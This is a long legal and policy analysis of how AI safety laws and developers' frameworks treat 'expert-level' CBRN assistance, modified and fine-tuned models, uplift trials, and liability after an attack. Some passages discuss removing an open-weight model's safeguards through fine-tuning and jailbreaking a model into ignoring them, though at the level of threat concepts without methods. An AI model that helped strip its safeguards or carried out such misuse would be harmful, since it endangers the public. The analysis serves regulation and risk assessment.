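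The legislative history only hints at which meaning legislators intended. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeats the phrase without explaining it. Its discussion of biological weapons concerns "untrained malicious actors" and describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students spent an hour testing how much chatbots would help people without specialized training. This counts against the second meaning, because a law aimed at untrained attackers should not depend on whether an expert would learn anything. But the committee's chemical example is a drug-design system that proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents after researchers altered it. Few beginners could use such a list, so the committee seems to have worried about skilled users too.

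The third meaning fits the law best, because it matches the committee staff's view that the listed conduct used to require expert knowledge. The first meaning would make the phrase nearly meaningless, since any correct answer to an easy question is as good as an expert's. A court could still choose the first meaning, because "level" normally refers to quality.

### Expert in what, and who decides?

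Making a weapon takes several kinds of expertise, and an expert in one may be a beginner in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, describes a defensive exercise that shows this. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and someone skilled in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist.

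The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to establish much, and no team worked without the model for comparison. Still, the result suggests a model can supply much of the expertise that a scientist from a neighbouring field lacks. An official applying the executive order would have had to decide whether such a scientist was a "non-expert".

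Experts also disagree about whether a model's help is expert-level. Anthropic asked specialists to try to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and to score its help from 0 to 4. Help that saves an expert meaningful time but isn't expert-level scores a 2. A 3 means "expert-level, operationally specific guidance", comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide.

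Two of the chemistry experts thought the help was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while another scored it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2. If these people testified in a case under SB 53, whether the court found expert-level assistance would depend on which chemists it believed.

On a written test, Mythos 5.1 performed far above expert level. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. But answering questions is only part of what an expert does. The reviewers found that the model was overoptimistic in its first plans, made large errors of scale and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The same advice may therefore be less useful to a beginner than to a specialist, even when the beginner needs it more.

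SB 53 does not specify whether to judge a model by its test scores, by experts' opinions or by what users achieve, so the developer decides first and a court might have to decide later.

### Three users

Suppose three people use a model to prepare an attack large enough to meet SB 53's threshold, and no public-information exclusion applies.

The first is a member of the public with no scientific training. The model gives this person basic advice that any chemistry student could have given, but the person would have given up without it. The second is the science graduate in the test case, whose failed attempt the model corrects. The third is a specialist who would have succeeded anyway, but the model saves them two weeks of reading in a year-long project.

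| Wording | Member of the public | Science graduate | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order: lowers the barrier for "non-experts" | covered | covered if the graduate is a non-expert | not covered |
| SB 53, if help must be as good as an expert's | expert-level | expert-level | expert-level, if the model reads as well as a specialist |
| SB 53, if help must be useful to an expert | not expert-level | probably not, since an expert would not have made the mistake | expert-level |
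| SB 53, if only an expert could have given the help | not expert-level | probably expert-level | probably not, since a good assistant could have done the reading |

The rows for SB 53 cover only the "expert-level" requirement. SB 53 also requires the contribution to be material, and two weeks in a year might not meet that requirement.

On the third meaning, which fits the law best, SB 53 does not cover the case of the member of the public, even though the model made the most difference there. The model supplied a chemistry student's knowledge, which was decisive because this person had no chemistry student to ask. California's attorney general could argue that a model does what only an expert tutor could do when it answers all of a beginner's questions, in the right order, for months. This argument is reasonable for a long series of conversations, but it would not work for one simple answer,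 even a decisive one.

The executive order's example has the opposite gap, because it leaves out specialists no matter how much a model helps them. For each group, the expected number of extra successful attacks is the number of people who would try multiplied by the increase in each person's chance of success. If 2,000 untrained people would try and a model raises each person's chance from zero to 1 in 1,000, it adds two attacks. If 20 specialists would try and the model raises each one's chance from 10% to 15%, it adds one attack, though a specialist's attack might well be larger. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a law should not ignore either group. The EU's Code of Practice covers both.

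The choice of actor also affects how soon a model reaches a threshold. A complete beginner may fail even with excellent help, so a model has to be very capable before it can enable one to make a weapon. A test based on graduates gives an earlier warning because they need less help from the model. A leading expert may succeed with or without the model, so comparing the two cases would show little uplift.

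### The thresholds that developers choose

SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds, so each company decides whose abilities to use as the measure of help. The law expressly allows several tiers of thresholds, and a company can use a different actor for each tier.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. They appear in both its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The table compares them with the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

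| Threshold | Actor | Help and comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with no stated baseline |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | a well-resourced team | the model replaces one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon |
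| OpenAI, High | novices with a basic relevant technical background | meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or no human at all | an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can carry out the whole process with suitable equipment |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift | actors with low to medium resources | uplift that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |

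The user in the test case closely fits Anthropic's lower threshold, and probably OpenAI's too. Neither threshold requires expert-level help, so basic advice can count if it makes enough difference. Their wording doesn't cover a person with no technical background, but a model that could guide such a person through the whole process could almost certainly also help a graduate.

OpenAI's baseline has an advantage over the public-information exclusions in California's laws because it stops at 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model adds nothing to what a rival's chatbot already provides. Google DeepMind describes the actor by resources rather than by training. A wealthy person with no scientific education could hire help, while a trained chemist might be unable to afford equipment.

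These thresholds do not match SB 53's definition exactly. SB 53 quantifies the harm, but CB-1 refers only to "catastrophic damages". CB-1 and CB-2 also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, which were part of the corresponding threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy. A company that assessed only chemical and biological weapons would miss two of the four types of weapons that SB 53 lists.

### How Anthropic applied its thresholds in 2026

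In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. It found only modest differences between the two models, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The phrase "treated as" is cautious because Anthropic thinks it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It therefore adds the safeguards without settling the question. These include measures against theft of the model's weights and software that checks conversations as they happen. This is a sensible way for a company to handle an unclear threshold, but a court could not do the same. If a violation depended on whether the help was expert-level, the court would have to decide that before it could find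 one.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from research exercises in which participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgement. Mowshowitz, who also wrote the guides to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

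Time saved and CB-2 measure different things. A model could cut an expert team's work from three years to six months and still fall below CB-2 if the team also needed a world-leading specialist. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's case for that model rested mostly on the model's failures of judgement and original thinking in tests run by people. Such failures are good evidence that a model cannot replace a leading specialist, but weaker evidence that it gives a competent team little help.

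Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, shows how large this gap can be. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2, the higher threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model could therefore give capable attackers significant help without reaching CB-2, while the lower threshold concerned people with only basic training.

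Anthropic (2026) had revised the higher threshold shortly before, on May 26, to track "the threat model of concern" better. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The change looks like more than a clarification, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have found it harder to place Mythos 5 below the threshold.

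The gap has mattered less because Anthropic put extra biological safeguards on Mythos 5 and its successors anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many decisions now fall in this grey area, and proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to making a weapon. Under SB 53, a company that wrote such levels into its published framework would have to follow them, but it can drop a precaution the framework does not mention.

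Anthropic also distinguishes between users when it decides how much help to give. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This is reasonable, since researchers need answers that a company would not want to give to strangers. But the people who get the most help are then often specialists, and a law concerned only with non-experts would not count what a malicious specialist at an approved organization could do with Mythos.

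### Should the law name the actor?

If the law specified the actor, every developer would have to answer the same question, a regulator could compare the results, and evaluators would know whom to recruit for trials. Under SB 53, a company can change its actor by publishing a new framework with a justification, and it can redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. An actor set by statute would be public, and a company could not replace it with one that its newest model does not help.

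One argument for leaving the choice to developers is that the most worrying actor changes as models improve. Anthropic's 2024 policy referred to people with basic technical backgrounds. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes, and in 2026 it turned its attention to teams that lack a leading specialist. A legislature that had named only novices in 2024 might still not have amended its law. Developers also see how people use their models. A fixed definition could lead them to test only for the listed actor.

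This is a good argument against naming only one actor, but the law could set a minimum. It could require every large developer to assess how much its model helps a science graduate with no weapons experience and how much it helps an experienced team. Developers would still choose the tests and decide which other actors to consider. SB 53 could then drop "expert-level", so that basic advice that made an attack possible would count. The requirement of a material contribution already excludes trivial help.

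Such a rule would cost more to follow, since few people have the expertise to take part in trials with experienced teams. Companies would still disagree about how much help is too much, but they could no longer avoid the question by pointing out that the advice given to beginners was simple or that the specialists were already skilled.

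## Models combined with other software or modified by others

The help a person gets also depends on whether anyone has changed the model since its release. An attacker may use a version that the developer never tested, because other people can change a model in several ways:

- They can connect it to tools or other models, for example by linking a chatbot to a program that predicts how chemicals behave.
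- They can fine-tune it on their own data, which may teach it things it did not know.
- They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so that it answers requests it used to refuse.

Removing a model's safeguards mostly exposes an ability the model already had, while new training or a new tool can add one. These changes can overlap, since people often remove safeguards by fine-tuning. A law that makes the original developer responsible for both kinds of change needs a stronger justification for covering added abilities.

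### When a modified model counts

The 2023 executive order dealt with modification in a single phrase. A model could qualify if it showed dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them (Federal Register, 2023). The order had a separate rule for models whose safeguards blocked a dangerous ability, so this phrase mattered most for abilities that a model did not yet have. For example, a model that could be taught to help with weapons in a week of fine-tuning could have qualified before anyone fine-tuned it.

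The order did not define "easily". A modification that takes five specialists a month and costs $200,000 is easy for a large company but impossible for most individuals. The order also left unclear whether adding a tool counted as a modification. It defined an AI model as one component of an information system, so an official could have decided that adding a tool changed the system but not the model.

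SB 1047 was more detailed. In the final text from the California Legislature, a "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had modified without fine-tuning it;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

Fine-tuning that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million produced a new covered model, and the company that did the fine-tuning had a developer's duties. The original developer kept those duties for derivatives.

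The list left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25. At that price, fine-tuning with between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a derivative, but fine-tuning with fewer would have produced a model the bill did not name. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described 3 × 10^25 operations as the minimum for a fine-tuned derivative, but the bill made it the maximum.

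Under a literal reading of the bill, whether a model stripped of its safeguards counted as a derivative would have depended on how they were removed. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Someone who removed the safeguards by editing the weights directly would have made a derivative regardless of the cost, while someone who did so with $200 of training would not. A court would probably have avoided this result.

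SB 53 has no category for derivatives. In AGORA's copy of the law, deploying a model includes making it available to others for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore has to consider whether the release could materially contribute to an attack, even if someone else modifies the model before the attack.

A company that fine-tunes another's model becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. A frontier model can therefore have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to have duties under the law.

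The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act mostly follows SB 53, but it gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that had offered a model only as a chatbot might therefore have to assess and disclose the model's risks again before publishing the weights. This is sensible because, although publishing the weights doesn't change them, it lets other people change the model.

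### The European one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to use less than this.

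The table compares the thresholds for a company that fine-tunes a model originally trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Text | When the fine-tuner takes on a developer's or provider's duties | Operations needed in this case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | 3 × 10^25 |
| SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations of its own | just over 10^26 |
| EU guidelines | more than a third of the original compute | about 6.7 × 10^25 |

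If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, a company that did not know the original compute would face a threshold 20 times lower than one that did.

A modifier that becomes a provider normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks of the new version.

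The first RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but fine-tuning did not appear in its definition of a frontier model as summarized in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

### Contributing to the harm or to the software

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude some harm caused by a model combined with other software. SB 1047's exclusion applied if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause the harm, while SB 53's applies if the model did not materially contribute to the harm itself. One bill could therefore exclude a harm that the other does not.

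Suppose a chemistry program solves 90 of 100 harmless test problems, with or without a language model. Its results are so technical that only 2 of 100 novices can use them unaided, but 40 can when the model explains them. If one of the 38 who needed the explanation then carried out an attack, SB 53's exclusion would not apply, because the explanation contributed materially to the harm. Under SB 1047, the model's developer could have claimed the exclusion, since the program solved the same number of problems without the model. The state could have replied that a program has little ability to enable an attack by people who can't understand its results.

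The results can also be reversed. Suppose the model raises the program's score from 10 to 90, but the attacker needs to solve a problem that the program could already solve without the model. SB 53 excludes the harm, because the model made no difference to this attack. SB 1047's exclusion might not have applied, because the model had greatly increased the program's ability to enable attacks of this kind. The developer would still have had a defence under SB 1047's main definition, which required the model to have caused or materially enabled the harm.

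SB 1047's wording is easier to apply before a release, because evaluators can run a program with and without the model and compare the results. SB 53's wording is better for investigating an actual attack, although the law mainly requires assessments in advance. SB 53's exclusion, which the FRONTIER Act copies, adds little because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution.

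Neither version addresses cases where several models help. If an attacker divides a project among ten companies' models, each developer could argue that a tenth of the help was immaterial, even if the attack would have been impossible without the combined help. A court could reject that argument by treating each tenth as material, but the texts do not provide for adding the contributions together.

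The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) has no exclusion for other software. Under its principles, a provider should consider the software into which others may integrate its model, as far as reasonably foreseeable. Testers must also give the model tools like those they expect it to have in use.

### A chain of four parties

This example combines all three kinds of change. Company A, which earns more than $500 million a year, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million and publishes the weights. Company B removes the safeguards and teaches the model more chemistry by fine-tuning it with 2 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the original compute, for $200,000. Company C connects B's version to specialized scientific software and sells the product. A customer, D, uses it to prepare an attack that could seriously injure 200 people, but the police arrest D before the attack.

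D may have committed several crimes, but the AI laws do not regulate attackers. The table shows what each text would require of the three companies if it were in force and applied where they operated.

| Text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | report on testing and security | possibly the same, since its version took more than 10^26 operations in total | nothing |
| SB 1047 | test the model, guard against misuse of it and its derivatives, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | nothing | nothing |
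| SB 53 | assess catastrophic risk, publish a summary and follow its own framework | nothing | nothing |
| EU AI Act | assess and mitigate systemic risk | nothing as a model provider | nothing as a model provider, though rules on AI systems may apply |

The first RAISE Act would also have put its duties on A alone. It would have counted D's attack only if the attack met the act's conditions for intervening human actors.

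B used far less compute than any of the thresholds, and would have needed about 333 times as much to become a provider under the EU guidelines. Yet B made the model much more useful to D, and C may have done the same. A had to do its tests before B and C started work, and none of the four texts clearly requires anyone to test the product that D bought. Ordinary negligence law could still apply to B and C, but it would not specify which tests to run.

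SB 1047 might have left a larger gap. A could have argued that B's cheap fine-tuned copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so A did not have to consider the risk from it. If a court had agreed, nobody would have had any duty concerning the version D used.

Small changes to the facts can also leave nobody with duties under a given law. If A had trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations, neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have applied to any of the three companies. The EU AI Act would still have covered A, because the Act's threshold is lower.

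Under the EU guidelines, if A's licence clearly bars the use of its model in the EU and C still sells a product there that contains the model, C counts as the model's provider. A small software company could then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train.

Under SB 53, a permissive licence could leave A with less to report. Suppose D's attack had gone ahead and injured one person. If A's licence prohibited removing safeguards, B's change was arguably an "unauthorized" modification of the weights. SB 53 treats such a modification as a critical safety incident if it results in any death or bodily injury, so A might have had to report it. If the licence allowed every kind of modification, this rule would not apply, and one injury would be far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

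### What an open-weight developer can foresee

Developers of open-weight models object that they cannot control how others use their work. A does not know everyone who downloaded its weights, cannot see B's training data or D's conversations, and cannot withdraw the copies. Its licence would not stop someone who was already planning a mass killing. If A is held responsible for everything that B, C and D do, its only safe choice may be not to publish the model, which would also keep it from researchers who would have used it for good purposes.

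The reply is that A could foresee that people would remove its safeguards. This is hard to deny given Brookings' figures on how quickly and cheaply they can do so. The legal texts also account for this risk. SB 1047 included removing safeguards in its definition of "post-training modification", and in AGORA's copy of the bill, a developer's protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of such modifications. The EU's Code requires safeguards to be robust enough to withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider releases the model.

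The Code also requires providers to consider a model's versions together when they assess systemic risk, including versions with few or no safeguards, so A could not rely only on its official version's refusals. B's version may not count as one of A's, because the Commission's guidelines treat later development as part of the same model only if the provider does it or has someone do it on its behalf. A would still have to consider the risk that someone like B would remove the safeguards.

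The reply is convincing for abilities that A's model already has. A cannot control the model after release, so it has reason to test it without safeguards beforehand. The reply is weaker for abilities that others add. A can expect people to fine-tune its model on chemistry textbooks, but it may have no way to foresee what B could achieve with years of private laboratory data.

Evaluators could tell these cases apart by comparing A's model, without its safeguards, with B's version. If A's model completes 60 of 100 harmless stand-in tasks and B's completes 65, most of the ability came from A, which should have found it before release. If the scores are 10 and 65, most of it came from B. The compute thresholds treat both cases alike because B used a thousandth of the original compute in each.

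The EU guidelines come closest to accounting for the difference. Their basic test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of such a change. The Commission might therefore be able to treat B as a provider in the second case. However, its FAQ presents the one-third figure as the condition itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

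A better rule would require companies like B to compare their version with the original before distributing it, and to do a full assessment if dangerous abilities had increased substantially. This would be excessive for hobbyists who fine-tune a model to write poetry, so legislators could limit the rule to businesses that train powerful models on specialized scientific data or, like C, connect such models to scientific software.

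## Proving a contribution before and after an attack

A developer judges before release whether its model could materially contribute to an attack, and a court judges after an attack whether it did. These judgments can differ because a particular attacker may have learned nothing useful from a model that could help thousands of people. Another attacker may have used a model that adds little for most people to correct the only mistake preventing an attack.

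| | Advance assessment | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the model materially contribute to an attack? | Did it contribute to this attack? |
| Users considered | hypothetical ones | the attacker |
| Typical evidence | capability tests, expert opinion, uplift trials | conversations, search history, the attacker's notes, expert witnesses |
| Standard of proof | no figure in the state laws, though the risk must be foreseeable and material | more likely than not, in most US civil cases |
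| Who decides | the developer first, then an official who challenges its judgement | a judge or jury |

### What a null result proves

The best evidence for an advance assessment is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 (77 people). Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus.

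The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant. In a lawsuit, the victims' expert would stress that result, and the developer's expert would stress the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

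So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

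A developer could cite this trial to show that releasing a similar model in 2025 was reasonable, but not to prove that its model gave no help. The combined analysis put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, which is too low for most scientists to call the effect established. A civil court needs only to find something more likely than not, so it could accept that the models probably helped a little. It would still have to decide whether that help was material and whether it made any difference to the attacker in the case.

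Null results also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right materials before doing any physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain much of the failure that others had blamed on a lack of practical skill. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

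Companies can't run such a trial before every release. According to METR (2026), this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. This could work for a closed model, because its developer can strengthen the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, but it is much less useful for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

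### Newer trials and the lack of an agreed method

In a larger study of planning, Gupta and colleagues set a test for "material" uplift in advance. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical CBRN attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with a model. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale. To pass the test, the model had to produce a material improvement both when people used it from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan.

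Only the radiological plans exceeded the threshold. After the company added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded it in a repeat test. Yet the experts had found expert-level instruction in all four domains, at rates from 19% to 69%. If a court used these measures, a model could meet SB 53's requirement of "expert-level assistance" without making a material contribution.

However, no AI law contains a 10% rule. A court might consider a smaller improvement material if the attack could kill thousands of people. The participants only wrote plans, so the experts had to guess whether anyone could have carried them out.

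The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial from November 2026 that used a different baseline, the rival model Kimi K3. The developer, Reflection, compared how much Kimi K3 and its own Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This comparison suits a company that wants to know what its release would add to the models people already have. But if both models helped equally, the trial would not show whether either was better than a search engine. Such a result would also not support SB 53's public-information exclusion, because the law doesn't accept another foundation model as a public source. The trial was small and covered one virus, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection treated the trial as only one piece of evidence.

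Trials on computer tasks give much higher figures. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks*, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. This is compatible with the laboratory trial, since answering questions and growing cells are different skills. But a developer could choose whichever kind of test made its model look safer.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN capability and that rules depending on such methods can't be enforced until someone settles the terms. The claim about enforcement is somewhat too strong, because courts often decide cases on disputed science, and a regulator could reject an obviously weak test. But the lack of agreed methods does make it hard to compare companies. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no model report that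 met a common standard for chemical and biological tests. MCNAIR recommends that Anthropic develop new tests with outsiders and have others assess the risk independently.

### From higher risk to probable cause

Suppose 1,000 people try to carry out an attack. Without a model, 1% of them, or 10 people, would succeed. With its help, 3%, or 30 people, succeed. If the original 10 would have succeeded either way, the model accounts for 20 of the 30 successes, or two thirds. A court that knew nothing else about a successful attacker could conclude that the attacker probably would have failed without the model.

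If the model raises the chance of success from 1% to only 1.5%, 15 of every 1,000 people who try will succeed, and the model accounts for five of those 15, or one third. Any one successful attacker would probably have succeeded without the model, so the victims fail a more-likely-than-not test even though the risk rose by half.

In general, if the model multiplies the chance of success by r, it accounts for 1 − 1/r of the successes, which is more than half only when r is above 2. The table applies the formula to the invented figures and to the results of the biology trials.

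| Chance of success with the model, compared with without it | Share of successes due to the model | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 times (laboratory trial, central estimate) | 30% | no |
| 1.5 times (invented) | 33% | no |
| 2.62 times (laboratory trial, top of the interval) | 62% | yes |
| 3 times (invented) | 67% | yes |
| 4.16 times (computer tasks) | 76% | yes |

The laboratory trial's interval includes values above and below 2, so the trial could not settle the question even if the attacker had used the same models for the same tasks. A real attack also involves much more than laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The formula gives 80% for a fivefold increase but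 exactly 50% for a twofold increase, which is not enough.

US courts have used the same reasoning in drug cases. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Under this rule, when the chance of success rises to 1.5%, no victims can recover damages, although five attacks succeeded because of the model. When it rises to 3%, the victims of all 30 attacks could recover, including those of the 10 attackers who didn't need the model.

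Evidence about the individual can change the result. The model might add little on average because most people give up early, but help a lot once someone has reached a particular step and failed. If people in that position have a 0.5% chance of success without the model and a 5% chance with it, the model accounts for nine tenths of the successes among those who use it. The user in the test case asked for help after a failed attempt, so the figures for that group would be more relevant than the average.

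A model that fails the more-likely-than-not test could probably still "materially contribute" under SB 53 when judged before an attack. The law addresses risk, and five extra successes for every 1,000 attempts would be hard to dismiss if each success could kill hundreds of people.

After an attack, whether an AI model contributed depends on whether the law counts only help without which the attack would have failed. In the British case Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), a worker had inhaled harmful dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had materially contributed to the worker's disease, and it counted any contribution that was not negligible as material. A US court that applied this approach to AI would ask how much of the model's help the attacker used in the attack. An attacker who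 would have succeeded without the model might still have relied on it for half of the work. But if the attacker ignored the model's advice, the model contributed nothing to the attack, however much it had helped other people.

This is a better reading of SB 53 than a strict but-for test, because "contribute" ordinarily describes one cause among several. A defendant could object that this reading makes a company responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. That objection is strong when a court is awarding damages, but much weaker when the company only has to report an incident.

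### Negligence and product liability

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't let victims sue for violations, so a victim would normally rely on ordinary civil law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes negligence, which encourages people to take reasonable care, from strict liability, which courts usually apply to abnormally dangerous activities and many product liability claims.

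In a negligence case, the victim has to connect the harm to the developer's carelessness, not just to the model. Suppose a developer carelessly left out a filter that would have stopped 40% of requests like the attacker's. The filter would probably have let the attacker's request through, so the victim can't show that installing it would have prevented the attack. If the filter would have stopped 90% of such requests, the developer could still argue that the attacker would have gone to another model.

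A developer can also blame the attacker's crime, though courts often reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer who blames a user for jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) might have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can break the chain of causation, but argues that a developer may still be liable for negligently building a tool that is so easy to exploit.

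Even if the crime was foreseeable, a court may have to divide the fault. A jury might assign 95% to the attacker and 5% to the developer. If the damages were $200 million, the developer would owe $10 million in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, but might owe the full $200 million in a state where one defendant can be made to pay for the others. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability in general may establish a duty of care but doesn't settle how to allocate fault.

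Product liability depends more on the product's safety than on the company's conduct. U.S. courts have not settled how far it applies to a chatbot's answers. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over defects in a chatbot app but not over the ideas it expressed. A missing age check easily fits the category of app defects. Weapons advice is harder to classify, because the victim could call it a failure of the safeguards and the developer could call it speech.

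The EU is about to make these claims easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive applies from December 9, 2026, to products that companies put on the market from then on, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims normally have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But the directive contains several presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

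- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, courts presume the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts presume the defect, the link or both, provided the victim shows that what they presume is likely.
- If a company fails to disclose evidence as a court has ordered, courts presume the defect.

Suppose a victim of the attack in the test case proved that the model's weapons safeguards were defective. The attack is the kind of damage such safeguards should prevent, so the court could presume that the defect caused it. The developer would then have to show that the user would have succeeded anyway. This presumption could decide a case in which the model raised the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, because the developer might find it as hard as the victim would to prove what would have happened otherwise.

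The directive also prevents a company from reducing its liability on the grounds that a third party, such as the attacker, helped cause the damage. But under its recitals, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that the victim's complaint is about information. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect some developers of open-weight models.

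### Finding out what the model did

Conversation logs are likely to be the most important evidence after an attack. They can show what the attacker already knew, what the model added, and whether the attacker reported success after following its advice. *Acting with AI* uses such records as its main evidence for dividing fault between users and developers. Logs can also help the developer, who could hardly prove a jailbreak without them.

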